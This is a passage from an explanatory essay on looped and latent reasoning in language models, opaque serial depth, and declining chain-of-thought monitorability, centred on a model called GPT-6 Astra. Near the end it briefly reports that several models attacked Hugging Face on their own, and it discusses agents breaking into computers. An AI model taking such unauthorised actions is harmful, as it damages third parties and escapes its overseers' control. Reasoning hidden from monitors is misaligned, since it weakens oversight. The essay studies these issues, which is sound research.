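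But the last two rows of the table show that models with no continuous thoughts did almost as well. Most of the 19.5-point lead over written reasoning must therefore come from the training schedule, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be what limits models on this task. The written-reasoning model was also a weak baseline, barely beating the model that answered directly. These results are poor evidence that readable reasoning makes a model worse at planning.

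### Why this kind of recurrence is hard to train

In ordinary training, a transformer can process all the positions in a document at once because every token is known in advance. Coconut is recurrent, meaning that it reuses its own internal state as input. It has to compute its thoughts one after another because each is the input for the next. Training with n thoughts takes n + 1 passes through the network, which Hao and colleagues describe as a challenge for parallel computing. Six thoughts need only seven passes, but a model that passed its state along at every position of a 4,000-token document would need about 4,000 consecutive passes, compared with one for an ordinary transformer.

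Reinforcement learning on written reasoning also has to generate tokens one at a time, but the tokens are then fixed, so the training update can process them all together. With continuous thoughts, the update has to propagate gradients back through the whole chain.

A design from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, combines the two kinds of reasoning. It writes a token at every step but also passes its last internal state to the next. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reports that a version with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on MATH problems with the same or better accuracy. The reasoning was no longer shorter after the developers tuned the model to follow instructions. They didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning as much.

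### Looping the same layers before each token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, put the recurrence inside the computation of a single token. Their model, Huginn, has eight layers in three groups, and it produces each token as follows:

1. Two opening layers convert the text so far into internal numbers.
2. Four core layers combine these numbers with a state that starts out random, and produce a new state.
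3. The core layers run again on the new state and the same converted text, as many times as the user chooses.
4. Two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random around an average of 32 so that the model would work with different amounts of computation. They tested it with up to 64 loops.

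Coconut and Huginn differ in how long a chain of hidden reasoning can get. A Coconut model passes its state from each thought to the next, so the chain grows with every thought and has no fixed limit. Huginn normally starts each token from a fresh state, so the chain ends when it writes that token. Later tokens can still use earlier internal states through attention, as in any transformer, but this doesn't lengthen the chain. The limit is easy to remove. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the final state of the previous one, which saved one or two loops per token and let the hidden state carry over from token to token throughout the text.

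Looping is also easier to train than Coconut, because the model can process all positions of a document at once and only the loops have to run in order.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. It scored 42.1% on GSM8K with 32 loops and 0% with one. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, leveled off after about eight loops. The GSM8K test used worked examples with written steps, so it shows what looping adds to written reasoning, not whether looping can replace it.

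Geiping and colleagues also trained the same design with a single pass through the core layers. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 10.2% on GSM8K and the single-pass model 2.2%. But the looped model sent each token through 132 layers and the single-pass model through 8, so it used far more computing. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computing as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. A developer with that much computing available would want to know whether to loop a small model or train a large one.

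### Why later models loop less

Later models use far fewer loops. Ouro, a 2025 model from ByteDance with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its 48 layers four times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. Loopie has 20 billion parameters and runs each of its 27 layers twice in a row. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Loop the Loopies!* as the most powerful open looped model to date.

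Size can't be the whole reason for the fall, since Nanbeige is about as small as Huginn. Another reason is that developers began comparing looped models with ordinary ones that took as much computing to train. Looping a whole model four times roughly quadruples the computing for each token, so Gao and colleagues argue that Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10 billion parameters. The larger ordinary models usually did better in such comparisons, partly because their extra parameters also let them store more knowledge.

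Each additional loop also contributes less. According to *SMELT* (2026), a study of looping from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, earlier work found that running a block of layers r times is equivalent to having about r^0.46 separate blocks. By that estimate, two loops are equivalent to 1.4 blocks, four to 1.9, and 32 to only 4.9.

Many loops can make training unstable too. Geiping and colleagues' first large run stalled because each loop made the internal states of different tokens more alike, until the model predicted the same thing at every position. In the second run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops did no better than one. The third run worked after they changed how the layers rescale their numbers and cut the learning rate. Raschka recounts that Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two loops brought small gains but made training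 slower and less stable.

Loops also make a model slower when people use it. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every loop adds another full pass through the shared layers before the next token can appear. In standard implementations, the memory a model needs for earlier tokens also grows in proportion to the number of loops.

### What two loops gain at equal cost

Loopie beat an ordinary model that took as much compute to train. Gao and colleagues compared it with a 30-billion-parameter model over 800 billion tokens of training text. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Loopie trailed at first, overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead. Smaller versions of Loopie also beat their ordinary counterparts at four sizes.

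Gao and colleagues call this comparison compute-matched, but they matched training time on the same hardware. By their formula, Loopie does about 42% more computation per token in that time. It stores 27 layers instead of 48, which frees enough memory for each chip to process twice as much text at once and so waste less time. This would benefit a developer who pays for chips by the hour, but the result doesn't show that looping gets more out of each operation.

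*SMELT* is a better test of that. It compares looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with nearly the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier tokens. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers made each layer narrower, then added experts to restore the number of parameters. Within the range they tested, with models of up to 54 billion parameters, looping saved 6.8% to 18% of the training compute needed to predict text equally well, and the saving grew as training compute increased. In a trial with small models, three or four loops did worse than two because each extra loop required even narrower layers.

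A developer who does not use looping would need 7% to 22% more training compute to match one who does. This is one of the few direct estimates of how much hidden computation helps when compute is held equal. The models tested had not yet been trained to reason at length, so the figure could differ for a model that also writes a long chain of thought.

Two loops may not remain the best number. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), models with 700 million parameters averaged 38.8% on seven benchmarks without looping, 39.0% with two loops and 39.5% with four. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared a looped model with an ordinary one about twice its size, trained with the same amount of compute. With four or five loops, the looped model matched the larger one on reasoning tests but trailed it overall, and it needed more compute to run.

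### Measuring how much a model can compute unread

A model that loops through its layers twice may do no more hidden reasoning than an ordinary model with twice as many layers. To compare designs, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens.

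To calculate it, they break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each and count the operations along the longest path. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one. Adding 4,096 numbers counts as 12 operations, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. The method gives an upper limit, since there may be a shorter way to compute the same thing. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit runs from 4,490 operations for the smallest model they analyzed to 11,662 for the largest.

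In Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, researchers at the AI safety organization Redwood Research tightened the definition of a readable point. A model's output qualifies if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, if developers have added no new kinds of output such as continuous thoughts, and if they haven't altered the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

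L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the internal state and S is the length of the text in tokens, with the logarithms rounded up. Take a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer then contributes 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations.

| Invented design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, run once | 64 × 82 | 5,248 |
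| 32 layers, run twice | 32 × 82 × 2 | 5,248 |
| 32 layers, run eight times | 32 × 82 × 8 | 20,992 |
| 64 layers, with 1,000 continuous thoughts | 64 × 82 × 1,000 | 5,248,000 |

By this measure, looping 32 layers twice allows exactly as much unread computation as running 64 layers once. The looped model stores half as many layers and would probably be less capable. It is more worrying, though, because a developer can later raise the number of loops without adding parameters. At eight loops, its depth would exceed 17,000, which Sheffield and colleagues give as the maximum for any open model that reasons in text. Depth in open models has grown so slowly that they count even a doubling as years of ordinary progress. This is why reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping caused concern.

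Developers can add capability without adding depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic method to calculate the depth of two models that use a similar number of parameters for each token. They calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Opaque serial depth measures how much serial computation a model's design allows without written steps, so it stays the same even if training turns the model's chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because developers can calculate a measure based on design before training begins. They also concede that their formula overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro because the model performs some long sequences of trivial operations.

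### When a model needs to write at all

Some problems need more consecutive steps than a transformer can do without writing. Planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain is probably one of them, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but the theory doesn't establish where the threshold lies for a real model. Trained networks probably use the several thousand operations available to them far less efficiently than the best possible circuit would.

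In Hao and colleagues' experiments, writing out the steps helped GPT-2 much more on some simple tasks than on others. It raised accuracy by 26 points on GSM8K, by 5 on an easier logic test and by less than 1 on ProsQA.

Some of that benefit doesn't depend on writing at run time. Hao and colleagues also report results for an earlier method that deletes the written steps from the training examples one token at a time, until the model gives only the answer. A model trained this way scored 30% on GSM8K, keeping about half of the benefit of written reasoning. The method adds no layers or loops, so it leaves opaque serial depth unchanged. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and a developer who wants to save tokens has a reason to train it that way.

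### Reading the hidden states

People would lose less oversight of hidden reasoning if they could translate it. Hao and colleagues ran a continuous thought through the part of the model that normally picks the next word. In a mathematics problem, the most likely words for the first thought were often intermediate results needed for the solution.

Looped models are easier to read in this way because Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops when training theirs. The closing layers therefore had to be able to turn the state after almost any loop into a sensible prediction, so an observer can check what the model would write after 5 loops, after 10, and so on. To save computing, Geiping and colleagues ended the loops once the prediction had almost stopped changing. This lowered the model's score on a test of conversation only from 5.63 to 5.56. It also showed that questions about moral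 scenarios needed an average of 3.5 more loops than high-school mathematics.

These predictions reveal much less than a chain of thought does. They show which word the model rates most likely at each loop, and perhaps that this word changed, but not why. Some of the computation may not correspond to words at all. When Huginn worked with numbers, Geiping and colleagues saw its internal states move in orbits, a pattern that a list of likely next words wouldn't show.

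Other tools may be better at interpreting hidden states. Google DeepMind researchers studied DiffusionGemma, which repeatedly revises a whole passage and passes hidden states from one revision to the next. They argued that they could often work out what those states represent. Redwood Research considers such work worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expects it to become less effective as models grow.

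## What frontier systems show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers compared models that differed in one main respect, such as the reward or the number of loops. Developers rarely publish such comparisons for frontier systems, the most capable models of their time. A new release usually differs from the last in size, data, design and training. If it is both more capable and harder to monitor, one change may have caused the other, or the two may be unrelated.

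If a highly capable model reasons in readable text, then readable reasoning doesn't rule out that level of capability. But nobody can tell from its release alone how capable the model would have been if its developer hadn't cared about readability.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more capable than the company's earlier models but harder to monitor. In apparent contrast, AI systems that same autumn solved famous open problems in mathematics and wrote many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check.

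### How much Astra can do without writing

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, the company acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The clearest capability figures come from AISI tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI gave Sol and Astra competition mathematics problems to solve without a chain of thought. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the problems that the model solves half the time. Sol's was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9, more than eight times as long. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high because some of the problems or answers may have been in its training data.

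Astra's result was far above the earlier trend. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the no-CoT horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Redwood put GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, at about 3 minutes and projected that the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes requires 3.1 doublings, which would take more than three years at Redwood's central rate and about 17 months at the fastest rate in the interval, but both models came out in 2026. The comparison is rough because Redwood and AISI used different problems.

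Redwood's tests cover much more than mathematics. Astra's horizon on them is hard to calculate because it gets at least 98% of the questions right on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and there are too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer questions gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks, and assuming that Astra fails all of them, lowers it to 19 minutes.

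Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 gets 39% of the competition mathematics problems in these tests right, and Astra gets 77%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scores 64% and Astra scores 89%, again without written reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 50% on GPQA Diamond with written reasoning in Anwar and colleagues' experiment. Astra improved on so many kinds of test that contamination of one set of mathematics problems probably doesn't explain the whole jump. It still finds some puzzles hard, such as sudoku, where it scores 31% compared with 25% for GPT-5.5.

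Astra still writes out its reasoning on harder problems. According to the AISI results that OpenAI published, this reasoning is more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5 and has more unclear phrases, but a reader can generally understand it. AISI expects some of these phrases would make sense in context. It also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible later in a task with many steps.

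Astra shows that a model could be at the frontier in September 2026 while reasoning in mostly readable text. It doesn't show whether Astra would have been less capable with clearer reasoning, or more capable if it had been free to reason in any form.

### What limiting the loops may have cost

Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses looping. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

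This suggests that OpenAI gave up something for legibility, since a developer has little reason to limit a technique for legibility unless using more of it would bring some benefit. But OpenAI hasn't published how much it gave up, and it could be close to nothing. Nanbeige's developers, for example, gained little from using more than two loops.

Suppose a model scores 80% with two loops and 81% with four. A developer who stops at two to keep the reasoning legible loses one point. But if four loops would make the model too slow to sell, the developer would have stopped at two anyway, so keeping the reasoning legible doesn't lower the score.

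Estimates of how much computing power looping saves vary widely. Kahn writes that studies have found savings of 50% to 90% but doesn't name the studies, whereas the closely matched comparison in *SMELT* found 6.8% to 18%. Some of the larger estimates may come from comparing models by how many parameters they store, which makes a looped model such as Huginn appear to need much less computing power than it does. OpenAI used some looping, so it gave up only part of the possible saving.

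Pachocki also wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who replied that this would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops, currently set low. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra with much greater depth, perhaps after a little more training, and whether this would make it more capable. If so, the gain in capability minus the cost of the extra computing would directly measure what OpenAI gives up by keeping the depth low.

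### Better prediction brings more hidden reasoning

Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder even without changes in architecture. OpenAI gave evidence for this in November, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The main quantity in this evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

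perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of their logarithms is log(1/4), so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which is its logarithm.

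Researchers usually measure perplexity on the base model, which has been trained to predict text but has had no further training. OpenAI found that models with lower base-model perplexity are better at reasoning without a chain of thought. One likely reason is that people often write down a result without the working. For example, to predict "79" in the sentence "We packed 12 trays of 8 eggs, 17 broke, and that left 79," a model has to do the arithmetic before it writes the next token. Training for better prediction therefore rewards reasoning that isn't written out.

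OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. It linked reinforcement learning and training on model-written data to CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. In AISI's tests, Astra followed such an instruction 93% of the time and Sol 48%. OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

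If hidden reasoning improves whenever prediction does, a developer can't keep it at today's level without giving up some general progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) roughly estimates how much. Ivanov measured the capability of open-weight reasoning models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, but if it held for OpenAI's, the company could stop lowering perplexity and still keep about half its rate of progress. Even then, architectural changes could keep improving hidden reasoning.

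The link between perplexity and no-CoT capability is a correlation across models that also differ in other ways. A larger model usually predicts text better and also has more layers in which to reason without writing. Testing versions of one model saved at successive points in its initial training would separate the effect of perplexity from that of the number of layers, because perplexity falls during training while the architecture stays the same.

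### Whether looping explains the jump

OpenAI and its critics agree that hidden reasoning improves as models get better at prediction. They disagree about whether this accounts for Astra's jump or whether looping added a lot to it.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base-model perplexity and no-CoT capability are strongly correlated, but argues that architecture can raise no-CoT capability further. Part of the evidence is a new version of OpenAI's trend. OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend line, which makes Astra look normal, according to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post. The summary adds that when draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra landed about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra,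 a later version, landed about 8 above it on another.

Including a new model when fitting a trend can make the model look closer to that trend than it is. Suppose three models have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 minutes, and each is better at prediction than the last by the same amount. The horizon doubles each time, so a fourth model that is better by the same amount again should reach 8 minutes. Instead it reaches 32, four times the expected horizon. If an analyst includes the fourth model in the fit, the line becomes steeper and gives an expected horizon of about 21 minutes, so the model appears to be only one and a half times above the trend.

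Leaving Astra out of the fit is the right way to test whether it broke the earlier trend. But 6.6 standard deviations doesn't mean the gain was huge, because the unit is the earlier models' typical distance from the trend line. If those models lie very close to the line, even a modest gain is many standard deviations. The result also can't show whether the gain came from looping or from training, because Astra differs from earlier models in both.

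OpenAI's figure for depth seems to be evidence against looping as the main cause of Astra's longer horizon. If Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, depth alone doesn't obviously explain why its horizon is eight times as long as Sol's. But looping could help by more than the added depth suggests. Suppose someone asks a model where a novel's author was born. The model first has to recall the author, then the birthplace. If it works out the author's name in a late layer but stores birthplaces in an earlier one, it needs a second pass through those layers, which looping provides, to look up the birthplace. This could explain why Astra scored 100% on a test that requires up to ten lookups in a row, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Better training could also explain it, for example by teaching the model to store facts in more than one layer.

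OpenAI could settle the question by training two models on the same data to the same perplexity, one with looping and one without, and comparing how well they reason without writing out their steps. If the looped model reasoned better, the difference would be due to its architecture.

Monitorability appears to be declining more broadly. In its pre-release tests of frontier models, AISI has been tracking the properties that make them monitorable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. If models without loops show similar declines, looping can't be the full explanation.

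### Proofs that a computer can check

The second development is the use of the proof language Lean to check final solutions. Lean tests every inference in a formal proof against a fixed set of rules. A person can therefore trust the proof without following it, if they trust the checker and have made sure that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, most of them from a single prompt. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026).

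OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). Lean rejects an inference that depends on a wrong sign, but such an error can still appear in a paper with Lean code if the code doesn't cover that part of the paper or if the formal statement doesn't match the one in the text.

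On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computing the determinant of a large table takes only a moderate number of additions and multiplications, but the new proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions.

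These results show that AI systems can reach the frontier of mathematics while producing final solutions that anyone with a computer can check. As with DeepSeekMath-V2, there is no version with less checkable solutions to compare them with. OpenAI's model may have guessed correctly on some of the roughly 3,600 problems where it reported no progress, but the published results would not show this.

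The reasoning behind a checked proof may also have been unreadable, because a model can write the Lean code afterward, much as a translator handled the presentation for Kim and Lee's solver. The code may not help a person understand why the theorem is true either, since a formal proof can run to thousands of lines that no person reads.

The two developments are therefore compatible. A future model could write reasoning far more cryptic than Astra's, or none at all, and still produce correct formal proofs.

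### The extra work of a formal proof

Developers can also prove facts about software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Each proof covers only particular properties. The proof for one library for RISC-V chips shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but the library could still give wrong results.

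The extra effort of proving a program correct is called its verification burden:

verification burden = cost of proving the program correct / cost of writing it with ordinary testing

If a model uses 100,000 tokens to write and test a program and 1 million to prove it correct, the burden is 10. The best-known figure for human programmers comes from seL4, the core of an operating system. Writing it took about 4 person-years and proving it correct took 20, for a burden of 5. The total effort was six times that of writing the program alone, so in Leike's terms the tax was 500%.

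AI has made proofs much cheaper, but this doesn't necessarily lower the burden, because AI has also made programs cheaper to write. If both costs fell by 99%, the burden of seL4 would still be 5, and a developer could still write six unproved programs of that kind for the price of one proved program. The burden would fall only if AI cut the cost of proving by a larger percentage than the cost of programming.

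Researchers could easily measure this ratio by counting the tokens a model uses for each part of the work, but they seldom publish it. FVAPPS, VERINA and CLEVER, three benchmarks for AI-written programs with proofs, report how often models succeed but not how many tokens the proofs take compared with the programs. People may also have to do some of the work. For CLEVER, people spent about 25 minutes writing some of the formal specifications, which state what a program should do, and about 15 minutes reviewing each one.

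Developers can limit the extra work by proving only the most important parts of a system. If proving code adds five times the work of writing it, proving only a critical tenth of the code adds 50% to the work of the whole project, instead of 500%. Some of the proof work may have to be repeated, because a change to the code can break the proof. Tools built for one kind of program can make later proofs of the same kind easier, though they may not help with other kinds.

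A developer can use this approach only if someone can formally define what counts as correct. That is possible for a memory error or a theorem about the permanent, but nobody has a comparable definition of a sound business plan or a fair summary of a witness's testimony.

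## Arguments over whether opaque systems will win

Outside the few areas where a computer can check the result, a developer who insists on reasoning that people can follow has to compete with developers who don't. Many people who work on AI safety expect opaque systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow, to win that competition. Their case needs five premises:

1. Dropping the requirement for legible reasoning never lowers the best performance a system could reach. This is a mathematical fact, but the gain may be zero.
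2. With enough computing, training finds opaque methods that work noticeably better than legible ones. This is an empirical claim.
3. Developers can afford to train systems that use those methods. This is also empirical.
4. Buyers and developers value the extra capability more than being able to check the reasoning. This is empirical too, and the answer may differ between markets.
5. No agreement or law stops developers from selling such systems. This is roughly true today, but developers and governments could change it.

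### The case for opaque systems

The argument about competition is older than reasoning models. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* recounts that in 2012 Holden Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a "tool" by default, one that would supply information and leave people to act on it. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would be less intelligent and less valuable than agents, which act on their own.

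Part of the reason is speed. An agent that takes 200 actions of 3 seconds each finishes a job in 10 minutes. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve each action, the job takes 110 minutes. Branwen also argued that agents learn better, because a system that can choose actions can also choose which data to study and which computations to run.

A developer who rewards only the steps an overseer approves gives up some of that freedom and may lose methods the overseer can't evaluate. But Branwen's argument is about whether people or AI systems take the actions, not whether people can read the systems' reasoning. Today's agents act on their own and still write a chain of thought.

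Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computing, such as search and learning, eventually do much better than programs with human knowledge built in. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had repeatedly built in such knowledge and it had helped at first. If requiring human-style steps is another way of building in human knowledge, systems held to that requirement should eventually do worse too.

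The analogy has weaknesses. Language models learned to reason in readable steps by predicting huge amounts of human text, not from hand-written rules, and that is the kind of general method Sutton favored. Sutton's examples also have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game, which much of the work people want from AI systems lacks.

The premise about affordable training has become more plausible as developers use more reinforcement learning. Passing an internal state from token to token, as Coconut does, makes learning from human text much slower. It slows reinforcement learning less, because every model already has to generate its attempts one token at a time. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) lists the growing importance of reinforcement learning among six reasons to expect "neuralese", or reasoning in internal vectors.

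Suppose recurrence makes learning from text ten times slower and leaves reinforcement learning unchanged. If learning from text takes up 95% of the training time, recurrence makes the whole run 9.55 times as long. If it takes up 20%, the run is only 2.8 times as long. A developer who added recurrence after the model had learned from text would avoid the slowdown.

Reinforcement learning would probably be affected, though, because continuous thoughts also slow down the training updates. No published experiment has settled the net effect at the scale of a frontier model.

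Developers might want opaque designs even if those designs were no more accurate. Kahn reports that many businesses complain about the cost of the best models, and looping could lower it. Kahn adds that competitors have a harder time copying hidden reasoning by training a smaller model on it. But a developer can prevent much of that copying by withholding the chain of thought from customers. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI has done so since its first reasoning model, partly to prevent copying.

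### Forecasts that events have tested

Branwen's forecast about agents has held up well. By 2026, AI systems were operating computers and carrying out research projects, often with little human intervention. But leading agents still do much of their reasoning in text, so their success doesn't confirm that opaque reasoning wins.

Hidden reasoning has improved faster than Redwood's researchers expected. From data up to April 2026, they projected that the no-CoT time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. In September 2026, Astra had therefore reached about the level Redwood expected around 2030.

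Monitoring has also become harder at more than one company. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all raised concerns about monitoring in reports on recent models. Google DeepMind, whose assessment is the mildest, found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models but still considers its chain of thought legible and informative.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, thousands of AI research agents help a fictional company make a breakthrough in March 2027 that supplements its model's written scratchpad with a higher-bandwidth internal thought process. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes this forecast, which can't be judged yet.

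When news of Astra's looping broke, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wrote that, if the news was true, events were moving faster than in the scenario. Larsen became much less alarmed after Pachocki explained that Astra's computation was at most twice as deep as GPT-4's. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a frontier model with a fully latent reasoning architecture.

### Why legible systems might do better

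Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that training on outcomes works only if there are outcomes to train on. Long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research produce few outcomes, and these often come late.

If a developer trained a system to plan flood defenses for the next 20 years and rewarded it for preventing floods, the first reward would take 20 years to arrive. The developer could reward client satisfaction sooner, but the system could raise that by writing a more persuasive plan instead of a better one. Engineers can already judge many of the system's steps, for example by checking whether the rainfall data cover the right region and whether the budget includes maintenance. On tasks like this, a system trained on its steps could be more capable than one trained only on results, which would have no reliable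 reward to learn from.

This is consistent with Pachocki's observation that current training generally improves abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. If that continues, opaque systems could dominate programming and mathematics while legible ones keep an advantage in planning and policy.

The argument assumes that people know which steps are good, but experts on flood defenses may disagree or be wrong. A model might also learn careful reasoning from outcome training on mathematics and then use it on flood plans. None of the experiments described so far included tasks long enough to test this. Stuhlmüller and Byun warned that the choice to train on outcomes could be hard to reverse, because developers can't easily turn a working system trained that way into one built from understandable steps.

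Legible reasoning also helps developers find faults, as Ought's repairs to Elicit showed. Korbak and colleagues point out that it can expose problems with tests too, such as when a model remembers the answers or fails because of a software bug. A developer who misses these faults may spend months working on the wrong problem.

Investigators also need readable reasoning. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, and outside investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened. Alex Mallen, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, said it was unclear whether the investigators could have uncovered half as much without the chains of thought.

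Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If a developer trusts an opaque system with only minor jobs, a slightly less capable system that people can monitor may do more valuable work. A reader's comment under *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes legible reasoning as a gain in capability from the user's point of view. For example, a user who sees that a model has misread a request can correct it before it does an hour of useless work.

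Finally, developers may find it hard to move away from readable text even if something better exists. *13 Arguments* raises the possibility that reasoning in natural language is a strong local optimum, meaning that small moves away from it would make a model worse, and only a lot of additional training would make the model better than before.

### How the price of errors can decide a market

Whether buyers care about a small difference in accuracy depends on what mistakes cost them. Suppose a company needs 100 similar tasks done, and each one done right is worth $10. An opaque system gets 95 right, and a legible one at the same price gets 93.

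With the legible system, the company can pay a reviewer 50 cents per task to read the steps. The reviewer catches 80% of the wrong results, which the company throws away, and never rejects a correct one. The opaque system gives the reviewer nothing to read. The table shows what the company gains from the 100 tasks before it pays for the AI system.

| Cost of each mistake that gets through | Opaque | Legible, no review | Legible, with review |
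|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $945 | $923 | $879 |
| $20 | $850 | $790 | $852 |
| $200 | −$50 | −$470 | $600 |

If a mistake costs $1, as a clumsy product description might, the opaque system is worth $22 more than the legible one without review. If every buyer is in this position, a gap of 2 points could decide the whole market, unless the legible system's developer cuts its price by 22 cents a task. If a mistake costs $200, as an error in a tax return might, the company would lose money on the opaque system even if it were free. The legible system becomes the better choice once a mistake costs more than about $19.

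This advantage disappears if the company can check the opaque system's results in some other way. A program might test them, or the system might reason privately and then write a solution that a reviewer can follow. If the reviewer could catch 80% of its mistakes for the same 50 cents, the opaque system would be the better choice however much a mistake costs, because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

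Buyers who must trust a result have a reason to pay for a final answer they can check, but not necessarily for reasoning they can read. Many of them can't see the reasoning anyway, because OpenAI and others withhold it.

The buyer may also not be the one who pays for a mistake. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, that company suffers much of the damage. A buyer who pays only $1 for a mistake that does $200 of damage will choose the opaque system.

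### Why the outcome depends on coordination

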